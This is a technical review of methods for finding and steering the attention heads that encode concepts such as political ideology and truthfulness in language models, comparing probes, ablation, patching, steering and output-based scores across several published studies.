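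After researchers erase a probe's direction from a head's activations, the model may still be able to use the concept. In LLaMA-7B, the head that best predicted truthfulness had a second direction, perpendicular to the first, that also predicted it better than chance. Researchers can therefore train a new probe on the altered activations, erase its direction too, and repeat until linear probes can no longer predict the concept. Even then, the information may remain in a nonlinear form.

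Repeated erasing also removes more information other than the target concept. A direction that predicts ideology may also carry a politician's state or religion, so if the model's output gets worse, the loss of those facts could be the reason. Erasing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for general damage. For politicians, erasing directions that predict something unrelated to politics, such as year of birth, would be a better baseline.

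While Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences on political subjects, Tam erased one direction from its residual stream, the one that best separated Republican from Democratic tweets at layer 18. The model then completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a neutral description of his career. But it completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning about patient care and doctors' autonomy, which sounds conservative, and "Repealing Obamacare would" with a warning about a public health crisis.

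Tam suggests that the remaining slant could be spread throughout the model's weights or lie along other directions, or that later layers could rebuild what layer 18 had lost. Another possible reason is that a reading of zero isn't neutral, since a probe's readings include a part common to all texts of one kind. Setting every reading to the midpoint between the two parties' averages would avoid that problem.

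### Removing or swapping a whole head

Ablating a head by setting its activation to zero removes everything the head contributes. If the model then writes worse political statements, the head matters for the statements, but perhaps not because of ideology. Part of its activation is the same for every politician, and later layers may depend on that part. Replacing the activation with its average over all politicians keeps this common part, so it is a fairer test.

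An ablation that does no damage is also hard to interpret, because many heads carry similar information about ideology and others could make up for the loss of one. Researchers may need to ablate whole groups of heads.

Activation patching changes less. A researcher could run the prompt about Elizabeth Warren, replace one head's activation with the one it had for Rand Paul, and measure whether a conservative continuation becomes more likely. The patch also carries over whatever else the head encodes about Paul, so the researcher needs a patch from another liberal senator as a baseline. A patch from the moderate Democrat Joe Manchin would help separate the effect of ideology from that of party.

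Quirke gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters short tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. He ablated heads to find those whose removal hurt performance on one kind of task more than on the others. Probes on the top five heads together could identify the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. These heads therefore affected the models' answers, and their activations contained information about the kind of task.

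In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the top five heads for clock times reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied this head's activation from a prompt that required adding times into one that required subtracting them. The probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. When both prompts required the same operation, the patch raised the probability of the source prompt's answer by a factor of about 3.8, so the first result doesn't show that the head carries the instruction to add. The head was carrying over general context from the source prompt, and the operation had no visible effect of its own.

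Other heads had almost no effect when he moved their activations:

| Model and task | Head (counting from 0) | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3, comparisons | layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama-3, comparisons | layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

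None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way clearly transferred an operation. He covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and he doesn't claim that no such head exists. Still, these heads had passed ablation, probing and repair tests, while the top heads for ideology have passed only a probing test.

### How steering works

Most of the experiments on politics use steering, which adds a fixed vector to a head's activation while the model writes:

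x_steered = x + ασθ

In the version that Li and colleagues introduced, θ is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. The researchers apply the formula to the K highest-ranked heads at every token the model generates. For ideology, a positive α pushes the output towards the conservative end and a negative α towards the liberal end.

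With α = 15, steering pushes the activation by 15 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value is almost never that far from its average. If a head's activation varied equally in all 128 directions, its typical distance from the average would be √128, or about 11 standard deviations, so the push would be larger than the head's ordinary variation in all directions combined. Steering therefore tests how a model responds to activations it rarely or never has in normal use.

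Values of α aren't necessarily comparable between studies. Kim and colleagues and Zhang give the same formula, but in their formulas θ is the ridge coefficients without rescaling to length 1. If a head's activations are ten times smaller, its coefficients have to be about ten times larger to make the same predictions. The product σθ then stays about the same, so for a given α the push is about ten times larger relative to that head's activations.

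The added vector is also the same at every token, whatever the prompt. After the output matrices W, each layer's addition to the residual stream is

α(σ₁W₁θ₁ + σ₂W₂θ₂ + …)

summed over the steered heads in that layer. Li and colleagues point out that this sum can be stored in the model permanently as a constant. If steering works, it shows that later layers respond to this constant. It doesn't show that the heads normally send such a signal. A researcher could ablate the heads and still add the constant in their place.

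### Steering towards true answers

Li and colleagues tested steering on LLaMA-7B's answers to TruthfulQA. A model could avoid all false answers by always replying "I have no comment", so they multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness. They chose the best α for each method separately:

| Vector added | Heads steered | α | True and informative | Change in next-token probabilities |
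|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random direction | Top-ranked | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe's direction | Top-ranked | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean-difference direction | Top-ranked | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |
| Mean-difference direction | All | 5 | 35.4% | 0.08 |

The mean-difference direction runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. The last column gives the KL divergence, a measure of how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

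The probe's direction predicted truth best, but steering along the mean-difference direction raised the score more, by 11.8 percentage points compared with 4.3. The random direction added only 0.7 points, so the gains did not come simply from disturbing the model. However, the random direction changed the model's predictions much less than the other two did. A stricter control would use a random direction that changes the predictions as much as the mean-difference direction does, as measured by KL divergence.

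The directions learned from TruthfulQA also helped on three other sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, so the directions must affect more than the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor push

Suppose a head's activation has two numbers. The first is the sum of a politician's ideology and fame, and the second is fame alone. The best probe for ideology subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves ideology exactly. Its direction is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1.

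If liberals and conservatives are equally famous on average, their average activations differ only in the first number, so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0). Adding a vector of length 1 in this direction raises the first number by 1 and doesn't change the second. Adding a vector of the same length in the probe's direction raises the first number by only 0.71 and also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with ideology. The probe uses the second number to cancel noise, but there is no noise to cancel when the researcher is adding a vector.

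Pushing along the mean-difference direction works better if the later layers use only the first number, while pushing along the probe's direction works better if they subtract the second number, as the probe does. The results for LLaMA-7B fit the first possibility, but they come from one model and one concept.

In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean-difference direction was much worse than the probe's direction at separating the parties' tweets. Tam steered only with the probe's direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the worse predictor steers better there too.

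A similar comparison is possible in the ideology study without a new method. When the averages are subtracted first and λ is very large, the ridge coefficients point in nearly the same direction as the covariances between each activation number and the ideology scores. That direction is the equivalent of the mean difference when the label is a score. Llama-2's best score hardly fell at λ = 1,000, so steering with the coefficients from λ = 1 and λ = 1,000 would compare two directions that predict almost equally well.

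### Steering political statements

Kim and colleagues asked three models to write statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change. They used seven values of α from −30 to 30 and six values of K from 16 to 96. Each model wrote one statement for every combination of issue, α and K, for a total of 1,134.

GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay. Ten people, chosen to include Democrats, Republicans and independents, also rated 21 of Llama-2's essays. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.952 with GPT-4o's.

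With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Each correlation comes from 189 essays. With that many essays, chance alone would typically produce a correlation within about 0.07 of zero, so steering clearly had an effect in all three models. It was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and least reliable on free speech and trust in science.

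Vicuna had the most accurate ideology probes of the three models but responded least to steering. Averaging more than 32 heads made predictions slightly worse, while steering became more effective as Kim and colleagues added heads. But each extra head also increases the total size of the intervention, so steering 96 heads isn't directly comparable with steering 32 at the same α.

The steered essays don't always express a coherent opinion. With α = 20, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. With α beyond ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's responses coherent. In one of these responses, Mistral repeated "or are not able to work" over and over.

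Kim and colleagues also checked whether steering only brought out opinions the model had memorised. They gave Llama-2 factual summaries of two events from after its training cutoff, a law on nuclear energy and a strike by US car workers. The correlations between α and slant were 0.479 and 0.470. Both are only just statistically significant with 21 essays per event, but they suggest that steering can affect how the model writes about new events. Llama-2 supported the nuclear law whether it was steered left or right, but it emphasised environmental justice more when steered left and energy security more when steered right.

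Tam got more dramatic changes by steering the residual stream at layer 18. When steered to the left, Llama-3.1 wrote that Medicare for All would be a fairer and more effective system. When steered to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a Republican congressman. But its responses opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered. Tam used 150 prompts and described the patterns with examples, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than in the work with rated essays.

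### Heads that predict but don't steer

The effect of steering a head seems to depend heavily on the head's depth. When Kim and colleagues steered heads in layers 1 to 21, the correlation between α and the text's slant was 0.540. In layers 22 to 32, it was −0.022, so steering those heads left or right made no measurable difference to the slant.

Some of those later heads predict ideology very well. Vicuna's best head for ideology is in layer 24, and five of its top ten are in layer 22 or above. If the result applies to Vicuna, those five heads are in layers where steering has no effect.

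It isn't clear that the result applies to Vicuna. Kim and colleagues describe the experiment as an analysis of Llama-2, but the caption of the results figure lists all three models. Llama-2 has a smaller version of the same mismatch, since its seventh-best head is in layer 26 and scores 0.840.

The number of heads may also explain some of the difference. The caption gives K = 96, but it's unclear whether the researchers steered 96 heads in each region or split 96 between the two. Most of Llama-2's top heads are in the middle layers, so a split might leave only a few in the later region. Steering the same number of heads in both regions would show whether the number of heads contributes to the difference.

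Late heads are likely to predict well but steer badly. They can read information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, but a change made late in the model has few layers left to act on it. Tam chose layer 18 for this reason, although the probe with the highest AUC was in the last layer. A ranking by predictive power doesn't account for how many layers come after each head.

### Judging bias and casting votes

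Zhang tested whether the same directions affect tasks other than writing political statements. GPT-4o-mini generated 240 one-sentence policy statements in the style of 40 US lawmakers, and the steered models had to classify each as biased towards a liberal or a conservative viewpoint.

With 32 heads steered and α = −30, which pushes to the left, Llama-2 called most of the statements conservative. With α = 30, it called most of the same statements liberal. Zhang interprets this as a change in the model's own viewpoint, so that after a push to the left, everything else appears to be further right. These are the correlations between α and the average label:

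| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

A negative value is meant to show that steering to the left produced more conservative labels. (The paper codes liberal labels as 2 and conservative ones as −2, which would make that correlation positive, so the signs in the table were presumably reversed at some point.)

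Each correlation uses only seven points, one for each α, and each point is an average over all 240 statements. Averaging removes most of the variation between statements, which makes values near −1 easier to get. A correlation of −0.99 means that the averages lie almost on a straight line, but the line could be steep or nearly flat. The counts of changed labels are better evidence that the effect in Llama-2 is large.

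Llama-3.1 mostly went the other way, calling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang suggests that this model represents its own ideology and its perception of bias along the same axis. That may be right, but if a shift either way counts as evidence that the model uses the direction, the test can hardly fail. A simpler explanation is that steering towards "liberal" makes the model more likely to write that word. Asking it to answer with arbitrary letters, such as A for liberal and B for conservative, would help to test this.

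The directions had much less effect on simulated voting. In a 2026 thesis, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden at every steering strength. Steering to the right moved the conservative persona slightly but inconsistently towards Trump in Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. In Llama-2, steering to the right made a vote for Biden more likely.

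Zhang offers two main explanations for this resistance. Voting may depend on other information, such as what the model associates with each candidate, or the persona in the prompt may already fix the model's state so firmly that steering has little effect. Leftward steering also can't show an effect on a liberal persona that already always votes for Biden. Prompts about undecided voters, or with no persona, would leave more room for an effect in either direction.

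Quirke found a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a vector known to represent a comparison task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the success rate stayed at 0%. The personas in the voting prompts may have prevented steering in the same way. But explicit instructions don't always prevent it. When Zhang asked for a politically neutral rewrite of a statement, strong steering to the left still produced phrases about "systemic oppression".

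A readable direction can fail to steer the model even without a competing instruction about politics. In another experiment, Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside a longer calculation. In 32 attempts each way, adding this direction never changed the model's answer to the one the other operation would give. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one.

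### The missing control

The ideology experiments steer heads that rank near the top. They show that steering these heads can change what a model writes, but not that it works better than steering other heads. The comparison with steering all heads in LLaMA-7B doesn't show this either, because it changes the number of heads from 48 to 1,024 as well as their average rank.

The missing control would apply the same push to equally many random or low-ranked heads in the same layers:

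1. Take the top 32 heads and count how many are in each layer.
2. From each of those layers, draw the same number of heads at random from the ones that aren't in the top 32.
3. Steer these heads along their own probe directions, adjusting α so that the vector added to each layer is as long as it was for the top heads.
4. Repeat with, say, 20 random draws, then once with the lowest-ranked heads in the same layers.
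5. Compare how much the slant of the essays changes with α, and how many essays remain coherent.

The comparison heads need to come from the same layers as the top heads, because the top heads are concentrated in the middle of the model, where steering may work well whichever heads a researcher chooses. Comparison heads drawn from all 32 layers would include many from the last third, where steering seems to do little, so the top heads would look special because of their layers.

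If steering random heads in the same layers worked as well as steering the top-ranked heads, the probe ranking would be useful mainly for finding the right depth. If it worked much less well, the ranking would be useful for choosing heads, although the random heads might do worse only because probes that predict badly have noisy directions. Using heads with middling scores would reduce this problem, since their directions are still fairly reliable. Steering the top heads along a random direction, as Li and colleagues tried for truthfulness, would show how much of the change in slant comes simply from disturbing those heads.

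### Do the best predictors have the largest effects?

The most direct test of a ranking is to measure, for every head, both how well it predicts the concept and how much ablating it changes the model's output. For each of the 552 politicians, a researcher could write a liberal and a conservative ending to "In 2019, [NAME] said that" and record which ending the model assigns a higher probability, and by how much. They would then ablate one head at a time and record how far this difference moves towards its average over all politicians. Ablating a head that helps the model give different politicians different opinions should have a large effect. For Llama-2, this takes about 565,000 pairs of short runs (552 politicians × 1,024 heads), which is a lot but feasible for a model of this size.

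The rank correlation between these effects and the probe scores would show how well the ranking identifies heads that the model uses. Researchers should compute it within layers as well as over the whole model, because both quantities depend on depth. A low correlation could also come from noisy measurements. For example, the effects might correlate at 0.5 with those from a repeat of the ablation test using different endings, and the probe scores at 0.9 with those from a repeat of the probing. The highest expected correlation between effects and probe scores would then be about √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67, even if the two true rankings were identical.

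The evidence so far suggests that the agreement between probe accuracy and causal effect will be far from perfect. Quirke chose his heads by ablation and probed only those, so his results don't give a correlation over all heads. But *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a 2026 study by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson that he cites, found that the heads with causal effects were largely different from the heads that encoded a concept consistently.

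*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared where causal tests located a fact in a language model with where editing the model changed that fact, and found that the locations differed. Unlike those tests, a probe ranking involves no intervention on the model, so there is even less reason to assume that its top heads are the best ones to change.

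## How do other ways of picking out heads compare?

Besides using probe scores, researchers rank heads by which words their outputs make more likely, and by how much the model's answers change when the heads are removed. These methods measure different things, so a head can rank near the top of one list and near the bottom of another.

### Which words does a head's output favour?

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token by a matrix that has one row, called an output vector, for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's output vector and the stream is that token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A head's output, Wx, is part of the stream, so it tends to raise the logits of tokens whose output vectors point in a similar direction.

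Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use these vectors to score heads for a concept. They need only a list of words, such as the names of countries, and no labelled examples:

1. Run a set of prompts and average each head's output over the tokens of each prompt.
2. From the output vectors of the listed words, pick the one that best matches the head's outputs across all the prompts.
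3. Fit the outputs with that vector, find the listed vector that best matches what is left over, and refit using both.
4. Repeat, typically for 50 rounds. The head's score is the share of the variance in its outputs that the chosen vectors explain.

Running the same procedure on the whole vocabulary instead of the list produces words that describe a head. For head 27 of layer 18 in Mistral-7B, the top five tokens were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", and the researchers labelled the head "Politics".

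A head like this could still be useless for predicting ideology. If it wrote the names of well-known politicians equally for Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, it would score high for politics, but its outputs wouldn't help tell the two apart. A high score means the head's outputs vary along the directions of the listed words, whatever causes the variation. Any fifty vectors will explain some of the variance in a head, so a list of unrelated words would make a good baseline. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the selection.

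To test the ranking, they reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs while Mistral answered trivia questions. Reversing 8 country heads (0.8% of all heads) noticeably lowered the model's score on questions whose answer was a country, and lowered it less on other questions. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. Each random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, a control that the ideology experiments lacked.

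Reversing 32 heads chosen for toxic words reduced the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and by 51% on another. Reversing random heads increased the number by 13% on the first set and reduced it by 5% on the second. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads removed almost all the colour words from captions, while a measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value.

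These results support the paper's claim that editing about 1% of the heads can suppress a concept. But reversing a head does more than remove it, because the layer then adds output in the opposite direction. The model might have performed well enough if the heads had only been removed.

### Does a head write the answer?

LOCOS scores a head only on the correct next token. Gema, Alex and Minervini designed it to find heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the question and the text use different words (*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, 2026). In their example, a head must attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki".

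If u is the output vector of the correct token, the contribution that a head makes by attending to token j is

φⱼ = u · (aⱼWvⱼ)

where aⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ the value vector. LOCOS adds up these contributions over the passage that contains the fact, then subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. The researcher therefore needs questions with known answers, and must know where in the text the evidence is.

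Suppose that one head attends to "Eiffel Tower" with a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", while another attends with a weight of 0.08 and has a φ of 1.3. A ranking by attention weights would place the first head above the second, and LOCOS would reverse that order.

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by ablation, replacing the queries of the top heads with averages. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the top 50 heads from the best attention-based ranking they took from earlier work reduced it to 0.292. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts that weren't in the text.

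Removing heads that push towards the right answer should make that answer less likely whether or not the heads retrieve anything, so this test alone can't show that they do. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which contribute strongly to the correct token but mostly from irrelevant parts of the text. The answers hardly changed, so the source of the contribution matters as well as its size.

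LOCOS wasn't always the best method. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the top 20 heads chosen by LOCOS left a score of 0.369, while ablating 20 heads chosen by a similar contrast in attention weights alone left 0.118. On two other tests of long-text comprehension, ablating the heads LOCOS chose did the most damage in 6 of 12 combinations of model and test.

### When probes and output scores disagree

Projecting a head's output onto a token's output vector is equivalent to using a probe whose coefficients nobody has fitted:

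u · (Wx) = (Wᵀu) · x

The model's own weights set the 128 coefficients.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) projects head outputs onto the difference between two answers' output vectors. A researcher could test for ideology in the same way by subtracting the vector for "liberal" from the vector for "conservative", projecting each head's output for the 552 politicians onto the result, and computing the rank correlation with DW-NOMINATE. If a head scored 0.85 with a fitted probe and also correlated strongly using this fixed vector, its output would carry ideological information in a form that directly affects the choice between the two words.

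A head that does badly with the fixed coefficients might still carry information that is useful to later layers. Suppose a middle-layer head brings "conservative senator" to the final token, and a later MLP uses this information to make "taxes" more likely. The head's output needn't resemble the output vector of "taxes" or of "conservative", so an output-based score could miss the head even though a probe could find it.

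Gema and colleagues say LOCOS can misjudge early heads mainly because later heads may strengthen or cancel what an early head writes, and MLPs may transform it. A learned linear correction for each layer can help account for the later heads. In Gemma-3-27B, it ranked two heads in layer 11 higher than the plain score did. No linear correction can recover a contribution that appears only after an MLP has transformed it.

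These omissions don't always matter in practice. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) compared heads chosen by their direct contribution to the output with heads chosen by a gradient score that also counts effects through later layers. Steering worked about equally well with both sets, and much worse with random heads.

The weights can also suggest which later heads could read a head's output. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures the overlap between the directions in which one head can write and those from which a later head computes its queries, keys or values. The measure needs no prompts or labels, and in GPT-2 small it recovered several known connections between heads. When a probe ranks a head highly, the measure could identify later heads that may read from it, though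 overlap doesn't show that a later head uses the information on a particular prompt.

Output-based scores can also find heads that probes miss. Suppose a head has the same activation for every politician and makes "we" more likely after "In 2019, [NAME] said that". A probe can't predict ideology from that activation, but projecting the head's output onto the vector for "we" would show a large contribution.

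### Which heads are better to steer?

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) compared the two approaches on maths questions. For each head, they found the mean-difference direction between questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They passed this direction through the head's output matrix and measured how strongly it favoured the tokens that correct answers usually began with. Steering the top heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by an average of 16 percentage points across three models.

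Choosing heads by probe accuracy worked much worse. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6%. Probes could decode correctness from most heads, so a high probe score did little to narrow the choice.

However, the researchers steered the probe-selected heads along the probes' directions and the heads selected by their own method along mean differences, so the choice of heads may explain only part of the gap. Their score also rewards a particular way of starting an answer. In the example they plot, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. Steering towards "To" makes the model work through the problem instead of stating a result immediately, which would help even if the heads had no special connection with correctness.

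*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) steered heads chosen by probe accuracy, using mean-difference directions. This had the intended effect in three models but not in Llama, even though Llama's best head had a probe accuracy of 78.5%. *LoFiT* (2024) instead trained small adjustments to selected heads. Heads chosen by probes consistently gave better results than random ones, but heads chosen through an initial round of fine-tuning did best in most settings.

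### Scoring heads by removing them

The oldest of these approaches measures how much worse a model does without a head. It needs no hypothesis about what the head represents, only a task with correct answers. Testing every head separately is expensive, however, and Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, considered it infeasible for the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters. They used an estimate instead:

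importance = average of |x · ∂L/∂x|

Here x is the head's activation and L measures the model's error on the correct answer. The gradient ∂L/∂x gives how much L changes when each number in x changes slightly, so multiplying it by x estimates how much L would change if the activation shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every head on an example.

Bansal and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring heads, 10% at a time. Average accuracy over 14 tasks changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

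A high importance score doesn't show that a head is tied to a particular concept. The top 30% of heads for a reading-comprehension task included 71% and 76% of the top 30% for two commonsense tasks, compared with 30% expected by chance. A head that mattered for political statements might therefore matter just as much for recipes. *HydraHead* (2026) points out that a low score can also mislead, if backup heads make up for the loss of that head.

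Some removal scores don't need correct answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets each head to zero in turn and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes on 300 fact-checking examples. For a model with 1,024 heads, that would take about 307,000 extra runs.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compares heads that represent a concept with heads that affect the answer. Seventeen models had to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. The researchers ranked heads once by activation patching and once by how consistently the heads' outputs represented a pattern across languages and answer formats. Like a probe ranking, the second ranking measures what a head represents, though it doesn't use linear probes.

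They then removed heads in the order of each ranking. Following the patching ranking lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did. With the representation ranking, the largest extra loss was 20.7 points, and it came only after more heads were removed. Heads that represent the pattern therefore matter to the models' performance, but less than heads chosen for their effect.

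### How much do the lists overlap?

Methods that estimate the same quantity can agree closely. Activation patching needs a separate run for every head. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate it, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass (*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, 2026). Pinier and colleagues found that the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B.

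LOCOS and activation patching agreed much less. Their top tens shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, well above the 0.1 or so expected by chance. Gema and colleagues suggest that some LOCOS heads matter only as a group, so patching one at a time would miss them. Others may write towards the answer early in the model, before later layers cancel the effect.

A correlation over all heads can hide such disagreements. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared their measure for pairs of heads with an older one in GPT-2 small. For links from outputs to queries, the rank correlation was 0.885 over all pairs, but −0.251 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Selecting pairs that way lowers the correlation by itself, but the two measures' top pairs also differed substantially. Researchers comparing a probe ranking with LOCOS or *Head Pursuit* should therefore report the overlap among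 the top heads as well as the overall correlation.

### Letting the probe choose the tokens

An attention probe changes which tokens a researcher reads, rather than how heads are ranked. A final-token probe can miss information that appears a few tokens earlier, and averaging over all the tokens can dilute it. An attention probe learns a weight for each token:

ŷ = a₁(θ · x₁) + a₂(θ · x₂) + … + aₙ(θ · xₙ)

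Each token gets a score, which is the product of its activation with a learned query, plus an adjustment for position. A softmax turns these scores into the weights a₁ to aₙ, as in an attention head. A final-token probe is the special case in which the last token gets all the weight. The probe can have several "heads", each with its own query, but these are part of the probe, not the language model.

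EleutherAI, a research group, tested attention probes on the hidden states of two small Gemma models. On one collection of datasets, which included news topics and short biographies, probes that averaged over tokens generally beat probes that read only the last token, and eight-head attention probes mostly did better still. On a second collection, last-token probes generally beat averaging probes, and attention probes weren't clearly better than last-token probes. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simple method suits the dataset.

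In other studies, attention probes range from much better than simpler methods to worse. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its written reasoning with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. With random labels, the attention probe reached 28.24%. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found attention probes consistently worse than averaging when one class was much rarer than the other, perhaps because the probe had too few examples to learn which tokens to weight.

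Attention probes applied to single heads could find heads that carry ideology at a politician's surname but not at the word "that". They would have to learn at least 256 parameters for each head from 276 politicians, so they would be more likely to overfit than ridge regression.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Question answered | Labels needed | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
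| Linear probe | Can a weighted sum of the head's activation predict the concept? | A label for each prompt | One run per prompt and a quick fit per head | Finds information the model may not use |
| Head Pursuit | How much of the head's output varies along the concept's words? | A list of words | One run per prompt and a search per head | Misses outputs that match no listed word |
| LOCOS | Does the head write the correct token using the relevant passage? | Correct answers and the location of the evidence | One run per prompt | Misjudges heads that act through later layers |
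| Removing one head at a time | Does the output change without the head? | Usually correct answers | One run per head for each prompt | Backup heads hide a head's role |
| Gradient-based importance | Roughly how much would the error change without the head? | Correct answers | One forward and one backward pass per prompt | Doesn't separate the concept from general usefulness |
| Attention probe | Can a probe predict the concept if it learns which tokens to read? | A label for each prompt | One run per prompt, storage for every token and slower training | Learns poorly from few or unbalanced examples |
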